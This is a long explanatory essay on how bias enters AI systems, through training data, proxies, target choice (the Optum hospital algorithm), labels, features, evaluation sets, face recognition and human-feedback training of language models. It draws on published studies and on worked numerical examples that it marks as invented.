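Dastin's report does not establish that Amazon's models learned to penalise the word "women's" by copying prejudiced recruiters, though writers often present it that way. A shortage of women in the records would not by itself make the word predict rejection. If 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, the word would have been useless for predicting who got hired. A model could have learned the penalty because recruiters had hired a smaller share of the women, or because it scored people by their resemblance to earlier candidates, most of whom were men. In the second case,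 the fault would lie in what the model was trained to predict. Dastin does not report what outcome the models learned to predict or what share of female applicants Amazon had hired, so his sources support the existence of the penalty much better than any explanation of it.

If the recruiters did discriminate, the records contained no mistakes for a developer to correct. They showed truthfully whom the company had hired.

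### Why deleting race or gender often fails

A natural response is to delete the sensitive attribute before training, so that the system cannot use it. But other features can serve as proxies, meaning that they stand in for the one that is gone. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people once applied to a firm, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The recruiters invited 40% of group A and 20% of group B to an interview. Nine in ten members of group A live in the north of the city, and nine in ten members of group B live in the south. (These figures are invented too.)

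| | Group A | Group B | Invited overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 180 of 450 invited | 10 of 50 invited | 190 of 500 (38%) |
| South | 20 of 50 invited | 90 of 450 invited | 110 of 500 (22%) |

The firm deletes the column for group and trains its sorter on postcodes. Everyone in the north now scores 0.38 and everyone in the south 0.22. The average score is 0.364 for group A and 0.236 for group B, so the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12.8. In other words, 64% of it survives in a system that has no record of anyone's group. If a share *q* of each of two equally large groups lives in its own half of the city, the share of the gap that survives is

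(2q − 1)²

which is 0.64 for q = 0.9 but only 0.04 for q = 0.6. Deleting the attribute therefore works quite well when the remaining features reveal little about it.

A cut-off can widen the gap that the recruiters produced. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 0.3, all the northerners pass and all the southerners fail, so 90% of group A and 10% of group B get interviews. That gap of 80 percentage points is four times as large as the recruiters' gap.

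Deleting postcodes as well would still leave schools, clubs, first names and writing style in the résumé, and several weak proxies together can identify a group almost as well as one strong proxy. Some proxies are also hard to anticipate, such as the verb "executed". If the firm removed every feature with any connection to the group, it might have little left to judge applicants by.

Deletion also creates problems. A firm with no record of who belongs to which group cannot calculate the 80-point gap, so it may never discover it. Some groups also need the system to have more information about them. The former conscripts scored badly because the sorter could not distinguish them from people who had been unemployed.

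### Data that misdescribe the world

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how common it is. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) gives the example that people mention heads more often than kidneys, even though kidneys are hardly rarer than heads. This weakens the defense, sometimes made of biased language models, that they have simply learned what reality looks like.

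To show that data misdescribe a social group, researchers need to compare the data with facts about that group. For many stereotypes, such as those about intelligence, people disagree about how to measure the facts, so Guilbeault and colleagues studied age. According to the US census, there has been no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce since 2009.

The team took 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from a database of English. In August 2020, they searched Google Images for each word and kept up to a hundred pictures. They then repeated the searches with "female" and "male" added, bringing the total to 657,035 images. Three people judged the gender of each face and placed its age in one of seven bands. Women's faces averaged 0.37 of a band younger than men's in the searches that did not mention gender, and 0.71 of a band younger in pictures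 from Wikipedia.

Judges who expect women to be younger might also see them as younger. To rule this out, the researchers used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film website IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These ages are correct, and the photographs may well be an accurate record of an entertainment industry that prefers young women. But they become misleading when a system learns from them what women and men in general look like, and developers use several of these collections to train face recognition.

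The comparison with the workforce is less exact than the one with birth dates. The census gives ages by gender only for five broad industries, so the researchers matched 867 occupations to these. Men appeared older than women in Google's pictures for all five industries, but in the census, women were older in sales, services and production in every year the researchers checked. Part of this mismatch could arise because the average for the pictures weights all occupations equally, while the census counts workers, though this difference would have to account for a reversal in three of the five industries.

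The pictures were also more likely to show men as older in occupations with higher status and pay. These links were weak, with correlations of about 0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Text showed a similar pattern. The researchers placed each of the 3,495 words on two scales, female to male and young to old, by comparing GPT-2's internal representation of the word with sentences typical of each end. Words closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models also linked men with older age.

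In June 2024 the team asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each request gave a name but no gender. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.9 years less experience. Text like this has no gender column to delete, and a first name was enough to stand in for gender. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it gave older applicants higher marks, and this advantage was larger for men than for women. Among younger applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

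OpenAI has long since replaced that model. The study also could not trace the result to particular training data, because ChatGPT's training data is not public. Post-training may also have contributed. The evidence that the model's assumptions came from the internet is that they resemble assumptions found there.

A last experiment tested whether such pictures affect people. Of 459 Americans, some searched Google for images of occupations and others for images of things like apples and guitars. All then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had picked an image of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than those who had picked a man. But they chose the images themselves, so part of this difference may reflect what they already believed. Even participants who hadn't searched for occupations guessed 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as female. Seeing images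 of occupations widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is the better estimate of the pictures' effect.

### How a stereotype becomes a statistic

The idea that a system can learn prejudice from ordinary patterns of words goes back mainly to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). Caliskan and colleagues used word embeddings trained only on web text. Word embeddings turn each word into a list of numbers, in this case 300, that act as coordinates, so words with similar meanings end up close together. The distances between words reproduced a range of biases known from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's associations by timing how quickly they sort words into pairs of categories. These biases ranged from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to associations with race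 and gender.

Their draft made a stronger claim, and its title included the word "necessarily", which is not in the published title. In a blog post about the draft, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan wrote that AI trained on language would inevitably absorb these biases. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* criticises later work of this kind for using short word lists and often omitting neutral words as a comparison, which makes it hard to tell how much of a measured bias is due to chance.

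A simpler measure shows how such an association can arise from counting. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Suppose a collection of text has 1,000,000 passages, with "nurse" in 2,000 of them and "she" in 100,000. (These figures are again invented.) If the two words were unrelated, they would occur together in about 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 200 passages. They actually occur together in 600, three times as many, so the PMI is log₂(3), or about 1.58. "He" occurs in 200,000 passages, so by chance it would occur with "nurse" in about 400. It actually occurs with "nurse" in 200, half as many, so the PMI is log₂(0.5) = −1.

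A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as they would by chance. The two values here differ by 2.58, so, relative to chance, "nurse" occurs with "she" six times as often as with "he". The raw counts of 600 and 200 give a ratio of only three because they don't account for "he" being twice as common overall.

A language model learns to associate "nurse" with "she" during pre-training, in the same way it learns to associate "kettle" with "boil", without developers specifying either link.

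PMI cannot show which fault the data have. The count of 600 could come from accurate reports about a profession in which most people are women, or from novelists who never imagine a male nurse. An essay attacking the stereotype also adds to the count. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) found a comparable effect with an economic bias, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The researchers gave two language models scientific summaries that described this tendency as a bias. The stronger the bias in the summary, the more of it the model showed in its own choices. However, the researchers had told the models to answer using only the text provided, so the result does not show that criticism in training data has the same effect.

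### When a language model picks up stereotypes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracks how models pick up social bias during training. The study uses open models, whose developers publish the training data and copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. It covers more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. The models have between 410 million and 13 billion adjustable weights, which is small by current standards.

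At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability after adjusting for length. The researchers used 1,677 pairs from a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 from part of StereoSet, both public collections.

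Researchers dispute the quality of both collections. In *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the first, annotators confirmed 80% of a sample of its examples and 62% of a sample from StereoSet. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla adaptation, corrects 47 sentences whose stereotypes were harmless or irrelevant and 58 that compared unrelated groups or attributes. Annotators for *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) judged 78 of 134 StereoSet sentences "not at all stereotyping". A model's score on these collections is therefore only a rough measure of social bias.

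With one of the smaller models, OLMo 2 1B, the score on CrowS-Pairs developed as follows:

| Stage of training | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pre-training) | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8% of pre-training) | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% |
| After post-training | 59.7% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the model's total increase in bias came in the first 7% of pre-training, and almost two-thirds of it came in the first 0.5%. The model was also learning to predict ordinary text during this period. The other models picked up their bias early too.

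The starting value of 46.1% shows a problem with the measure. An untrained model has random weights and cannot hold stereotypes, so it should score about 50% on every topic. But it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion and 28% of those about sexual orientation, probably because of the length and spelling of the words in them. By the end of pre-training, the score for religion had risen to 43%. The model had moved a long way towards stereotypes, although the final score alone would suggest a slight bias against them. Changes during training are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

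To find out whether the bias came from word patterns, Yahia and colleagues calculated PMI in samples of the models' training text, counting two words as occurring together if they were within forty words of each other. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the PMI of the word that contradicts the stereotype from that of the word that fits it, as in the nurse example, where the difference is 1.58 − (−1) = 2.58. They then checked whether the model leaned more towards the stereotype in pairs with a larger difference, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency.

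Before training there was no such relationship. From step 2,000 onwards it was consistently positive in both families and on both collections. It strengthened sharply early in training and then stayed fairly stable. This is better evidence than bias and language ability rising together, since almost anything a model learns early would rise with language ability. But it is still a correlation, and some other property of the text could produce both the word counts and the model's preferences. A more direct test is to change the text and retrain the model.

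### What happens when developers change the data

Training involves chance, so the researchers first measured how much the scores vary when the data stays the same. They compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Scores for physical appearance ranged over 19 percentage points, but this topic has only 72 pairs, so a difference of 14 pairs accounts for the whole range.

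They then compared 25 models with a billion weights each, trained on different data recipes, some of which left out a source. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both collections, but the race scores rose on one and fell on the other, and the overall scores hardly changed. Without FLAN, a collection of written tasks and answers, the overall score on CrowS-Pairs fell by 0.9 points, while the score for physical appearance rose.

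Other recipes kept only the documents that an automatic filter rated highest for quality. The CrowS-Pairs score rose by 3.7 points when developers kept the top 10% of one web collection, but fell by 1.85 points when they applied the same kind of filter to another. The StereoSet scores rose in both cases.

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. Each score has a margin of error of more than two points. The comparison also used only one model per recipe, even though changing the random seed alone can shift a score by a point or more. The recipe that stands out kept only the 3% of a web collection that a filter for educational text rated highest. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, but the StereoSet score by only two points.

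These results show that a developer cannot assume "cleaner" text is less biased, but none of the filters looked for stereotypes, so one designed to do so might still work. According to Stanford (2025), Guilbeault and colleagues have made the related criticism that companies rely too heavily on simplistic filtering. For example, a filter that removes insults would keep a million harmless-looking pictures of young women and older men.

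### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues also compared three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, before and after post-training. This time they measured how strongly each model preferred the stereotyped sentences, not just how often. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it shrank by between 1.8 and 4% in all three. Only three of the nine changes were clearly larger than chance, and all three were increases, for gender and profession in OLMo 2 and for profession in Qwen2.5.

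The researchers then added random noise to a model's internal representation of the group or profession in a sentence, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. Next they restored the original representation at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. Representations from before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training seems to have left the learned associations largely unchanged.

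Training on human ratings can stop a chatbot from writing a stereotyped sentence even if the model still assigns it a high probability, and this measure does not detect that change. The researchers also tried a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models tended to favour one answer letter whatever the question, so their low bias scores on it mean little.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pre-training to remove bias effectively. Their results show that the associations form early and that these three developers' usual post-training did little to weaken them. But they did not test any method designed to remove stereotypes during pre-training or post-training. The data recipes they compared, devised by other researchers, had mixed effects. The case for acting early would be stronger if someone trained two otherwise identical models, one on text with the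 stereotyped associations reduced, and found that the difference in bias lasted through post-training.

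## How design choices carry social bias

The choice of method left the village without a clinic, and other design choices can also put a group at a disadvantage even when the data are complete and correct. Builders decide what problem to solve, what to predict, whose judgments to treat as correct, which facts to use, how to weigh errors and how to test the result. The best-documented case comes from American hospitals.

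### Choosing the problem

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points out that the places should ideally go to the patients who would benefit most. To identify them, a health system would have to know how each patient would fare with and without the programme, but its records show only one or the other. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use the software to predict needs, which is simpler. The assumption is plausible, but it may be wrong for patients whose illness extra nursing cannot improve.

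A related problem remains even when the records measure the right kind of thing. Suppose a hospital wants to know how ill its patients would become without extra care, but its records show how ill they became with the care they had. If some stayed well because their doctors watched them closely, software trained on these records will rate similar patients as low-risk. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that choosing better records cannot completely solve this problem.

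Builders can also conclude that a problem does not call for prediction. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that a more accurate crime forecast would not solve many of the ethical problems of policing, and could hide some of them. One problem they cite is that many neighbourhoods have police officers who live elsewhere and may feel no stake in the community.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

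The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicts how much a patient's medical care will cost in the coming year. Cost was a reasonable target because sicker people generally need more care, insurance claims record its cost precisely, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. But treating the same illness can cost less in one group than in another.

Suppose each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of care in group A but only $700 in group B, where people find it harder to get to a doctor. (These figures are invented.) A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. People in group A qualify with 8 units of illness, while people in group B need 8,000/700, or about 11.4. Someone in group B with 10 units costs $7,000 and is turned away, while a healthier person in group A with 8 units is admitted. The predictions in this example are perfect, so neither more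 data nor a better learning method would help. The programme could lower the cut-off to $5,600 for group B, but it would need to know everyone's group. If it predicted illness instead, a single cut-off of 8 units would apply equally well to both groups.

To find out whether this happens in practice, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital to obtain the software's scores, the data used to calculate them, and the later costs and health of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Outside researchers rarely get such access, because most software of this kind is proprietary. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored above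 the 55th.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that black patients were sicker at the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

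The reason was that black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients were insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other causes, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and prejudice among doctors, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributed.

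The researchers also simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until patients of both groups at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the size of the disparity, but a better prediction target might not achieve as much, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no software can know in advance.

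A further experiment is a better guide to the effect of changing the target. The researchers trained three models on the same data, again without race, each to predict something different. The table shows the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
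| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were black. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, so which model is more accurate depends on what the programme is for.

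When the researchers contacted the software's maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the target, replacing it with an index that combined health with cost. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

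The company, Optum, nevertheless called the study's conclusions "misleading", because health systems also consider many factors besides cost when they select patients, according to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. At the hospital in the study, these other factors made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score. New York's regulators asked Optum to stop using the software or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI.

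*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The algorithm maker's own analysis largely addresses the concern about using one centre, at least for patients with commercial insurance. That analysis does not measure the bias in other companies' products, although predicting cost was standard in the industry.

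Later researchers have looked for ways to detect a bad target before building a full system on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. But this was a test on a known case, and the method can only compare targets that someone has thought of and recorded.

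### Who supplies the labels

A label is the recorded value of the target for one person, such as "diabetic" or "not diabetic". In medicine it often comes from one clinician's judgment, as *Bias in medical AI* points out, although developers treat it as the "ground truth". Some mistakes are easy to identify, such as a diagnosis of high blood pressure in someone whose readings are normal, but it is harder to say whether a doctor was right to send a patient home.

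A label can also be missing because nobody was available to assign it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of both groups had diabetes, records would show it in 7.1% of the uninsured and 8.4% of the insured. The records would accurately list who had been diagnosed, but software trained on them would rate uninsured people as less at risk, even though both groups are equally likely to have diabetes.

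The researchers corrected for this by modelling diagnosis as a separate step that is harder to reach without insurance. This improved their predictions of diabetes, but they had to estimate the size of the correction from outside the diagnosis records, because a hospital can't calculate how many cases it has missed from its own diagnoses alone.

### When more features make a system worse

Extra information can do harm, though developers often include every available feature because they assume it can only help. In the cost example, suppose groups A and B are the same size and equally ill, and the software is given only how ill each person is. It would predict the average cost of $850 per unit for everyone, and both groups would qualify at about 9.4 units. If it were also given last year's spending, it could distinguish patients who cost less from those who cost more. Its cost predictions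 would become perfect, and group B would again need 11.4 units to qualify.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found this effect in an artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 features and one with 128, which excluded past costs and demographic facts such as age, sex and race. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it selected more black patients, however many places the programme had.

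Their other main example is software that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one district and for a quarter in another. Two people, one from each district, had two arrests last year. The one from the heavily policed district had committed four offences and the other eight. Suppose also that everyone's offending moves halfway back towards the average of six the following year:

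| | Offences last year | Offences this year | Expected arrests this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed district | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed district | 8 | 7 | 1.75 |

Software that is given the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. A judge who reads the prediction as a forecast of crime will think that person more dangerous, although the second will commit more offences. Without the district, the software would give both people the same score, because their arrest records are identical. Equal scores would still be inaccurate, but they would not rank the two people in the wrong order.

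Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for leaving a feature out. Let *Y* be the outcome that matters, *Y′* the target that stands in for it, *Z* the feature in question and *X* all the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, dropping *Z* reduces the average squared error on *Y* whenever, on average among people with the same *X*,

Cov(Y, Z) and Cov(Y′, Z) have opposite signs

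Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Among people with the same number of past arrests, those who are heavily policed tend to have more future arrests but commit fewer future offences, so the condition holds.

Developers can check the sign for *Y′* in their data, but usually not the sign for *Y*, because they could not record the outcome that matters. The researchers had the same problem with real records of 25,918 felony arrests, so they simulated who would commit further offences. Leaving out the location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than otherwise similar people. It hurt when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again. A developer who can measure illness or crime directly, even for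 a small sample of people, is therefore in a much better position than one who has to guess.

Features that seem medically relevant can also introduce bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict strokes. None of these has much to do with strokes, but all are more likely to appear in the records of people who often see a doctor. The model could therefore work less well for people who rarely see one.

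With language models, developers may never choose the features, because the model processes a whole case description. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that a language model rated emergency patients as more seriously ill if they had arrived by ambulance. In the hospital data, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than black patients with equally urgent conditions. Together, these findings suggest the model would tend to overrate the urgency of white patients' cases. But arriving by ambulance can also signal a real emergency, so hiding it from the model could make triage less accurate for everyone.

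### Averaging over everyone

Minimising the average error favours large groups, just as minimising the total distance favoured the two towns. Suppose a bank has 900 customers in group A and 100 in group B, and a developer must choose between two rules for detecting fraud:

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |
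| Rule 2 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Training on the average picks rule 1, although it is wrong about two in five members of group B. If *p* is group B's share of the customers, the overall error of rule 1 is

5% + 35% × p

which is below rule 2's 10% as long as *p* is less than one in seven.

The developer could instead give both groups equal weight, or minimise the higher of the two groups' error rates. Either way, the developer would choose rule 2, which makes 30 fewer errors in group B but 45 more in group A. The choice of objective matters most when no available rule is best for both groups. An extra feature can sometimes remove this trade-off, as a record of military service would for the former conscripts.

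### The test that defines success

A test that reports only the overall error would show rule 1 as the better product. A test can also have the same flaw as the system it evaluates. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used health algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm that perfectly predicted the unequal costs in the invented example would have ranked first.

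*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known study of biased tests. It examined three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. The study also analysed two standard collections of test photographs and found that at least 79% of the people in each were lighter-skinned.

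Such a collection can make a poor program look good. Suppose a program misclassifies 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. Its overall error is 2.7% if darker-skinned women make up 5% of the test photographs, and 9.4% if they make up 25%.

These error rates are for guessing someone's gender, and they are now mainly of historical interest. Police and border officials mostly use face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. It can fail to match two photographs of one person (a false negative) or match photographs of two different people (a false positive). *FRTE Demographics*, from NIST, the American standards agency that tests such software, explains that false negatives depend heavily on picture quality. For example, a badly lit photograph of a dark-skinned person may be too dark to match. False positives differ between groups even when the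 pictures are excellent, and one possible cause is that the training photographs included too few people from some groups. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) reported that differences between groups persisted in the agency's latest results.

Official tests by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) show how large the differences can be in the software that British police use to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the software's false positive rates at one of the lower settings. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the police database that still return a match.

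| Person in the photograph | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Reporting only the figure for black people as a whole would have hidden a difference of about 25 to 1 between women and men.

The software was an old version. Its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office, the British interior ministry, said it had bought a different algorithm that showed "no statistically significant" bias. That is encouraging, though a test with too few people in a group can miss a real difference.

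The choice of setting also depended on what the police counted as success. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias was known for more than a year before the Home Office admitted it. During that time, police forces successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. But the number of potential suspects is a poor way to judge success, since false matches increase it as well as correct ones.

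### Does it matter who the builders are?

If builders' choices can cause bias, a more diverse group of builders might make better choices. Kusner and Loftus write that the shortage of women and minorities in statistics and machine learning "directly contributes" to unfair algorithms. Their example is face detection that struggles with black faces, probably because the developers trained it mostly on white ones. The example shows that training data matter. It is plausible that a more diverse team would have chosen different data, but the example doesn't establish this.

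Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the idea with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were taking an advanced programming course at a university, and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of facts found in a job application. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose scores on a standard mathematics test they already had. They also ran the programs on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

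The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first received training data that were unrepresentative in realistic ways, and the second received representative data. The third received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples. Within each group, the researchers varied the rewards for accurate predictions.

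The data were the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to rewards when the data were good. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with little implicit bias about gender and careers wrote programs with less bias. This result is more informative about gender than about race, because 29% of the engineers were women but only about 5%, or roughly twenty people, were black or Latino.

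Diversity did help in another way. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, while those of a man and a woman made more independent ones, so averaging across gender gave better predictions. If two programs have errors with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging the two programs' estimates halves the variance when there is no correlation, but reduces it by only 10% when the correlation is 0.8. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that both programs share. If each underestimates women's scores by five points, the average will also be five points too low.

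The experiment therefore counts against the claim that engineers from underrepresented groups automatically write fairer code. It is weaker evidence about diversity in general, because the researchers had already chosen the problem, the target, the data and the test. In the hospital case, the bias came from the choice of target. Someone whose family has trouble getting to a doctor might have questioned whether low spending meant good health, but the engineers in this experiment did not choose the target.

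The reminders made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and the group that received it wrote worse programs overall than the group that had only the reminder.

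## How human feedback changes a language model's biases

A language model learns most of its stereotypes early in pre-training, and the usual post-training leaves the underlying associations largely in place. But post-training does change what models write, since today's chatbots rarely insult a group outright. It may remove a bias, so that the bias no longer appears however anyone words the request. It may also only hide the bias in the kinds of answers that raters check, or replace it with a different bias.

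### From ratings to replies

Suppose that a model, when asked for a story about a nurse, makes the nurse a woman 90% of the time. Raters compare pairs of stories that differ only in the nurse's gender, and 60% prefer the story about a man, perhaps because their guidelines tell them to avoid stereotypes. (These figures are invented.) The developer trains a reward model to give each story a score, *r*, that predicts the raters' choices. The standard formula is

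P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

For a 60% preference, the story about a man must score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the story about a woman.

A training program then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. It also applies a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, because a model that chases the score alone can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

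old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the share of female nurses falls only from 90% to 86%. With β = 0.1, it falls to 14%, so the model now has the opposite bias. An even split would need a β of about 0.185, and developers don't normally choose β with nurses in mind. If the raters had been evenly divided, both stories would have had the same score and 90% of the nurses would still be women.

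The raters' choices reflect both their own views and those of the staff whose guidelines told them what to look for. The developer's choice of raters also matters, because this kind of reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone. In the example with β = 0.1, two in five raters preferred the story about a woman, but only about one in seven of the trained model's stories has a female nurse.

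Written rules can replace many of the human ratings. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, an AI model compares answers against a list of principles, and its choices train the reward model. A rule against assuming anyone's gender would favour stories that never reveal the nurse's gender. A rule against stereotypes might favour stories with male nurses, while a rule that calls for realism would favour stories with female nurses, since most nurses are women. Whoever writes the rules has to choose between these aims, and associations from the AI model's own training can affect how it applies them.

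Raters and AI graders usually judge one answer or one pair of answers at a time. Someone who reads a single story about a male bear has no reason to object to it, and cannot see that nearly all the bears in the model's stories are male.

### What reward models prefer

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models directly. They ran 27 models and studied five highly ranked ones in depth. One of their tests used 2,123 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from StereoSet. They counted how often each model gave the higher score to each kind and reported the result as log-odds:

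ln(share preferring the anti-stereotype / share preferring the stereotype)

Zero means no overall preference, and a negative value means that the model favours stereotypes. The results for one of the five, Skywork-8B, were as follows, with the log-odds also converted into percentages:

| Topic | Pairs | Log-odds | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 40% |
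| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 58% |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 64% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 51% |

The model leans against stereotypes about race and religion and towards those about gender and profession. The two tendencies nearly cancel out, so a developer who looked only at the last row would think the model almost unbiased.

The other four models were broadly similar. All five favoured gender stereotypes, and four favoured occupational ones. All five leaned against religious stereotypes, and four clearly leaned against racial ones. The evidence on religion is weak because there were only 78 pairs, and just one model's result clearly differed from chance. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. Seven leaned towards racial stereotypes and seven against, so leaning against them is mainly a feature of the leading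 models.

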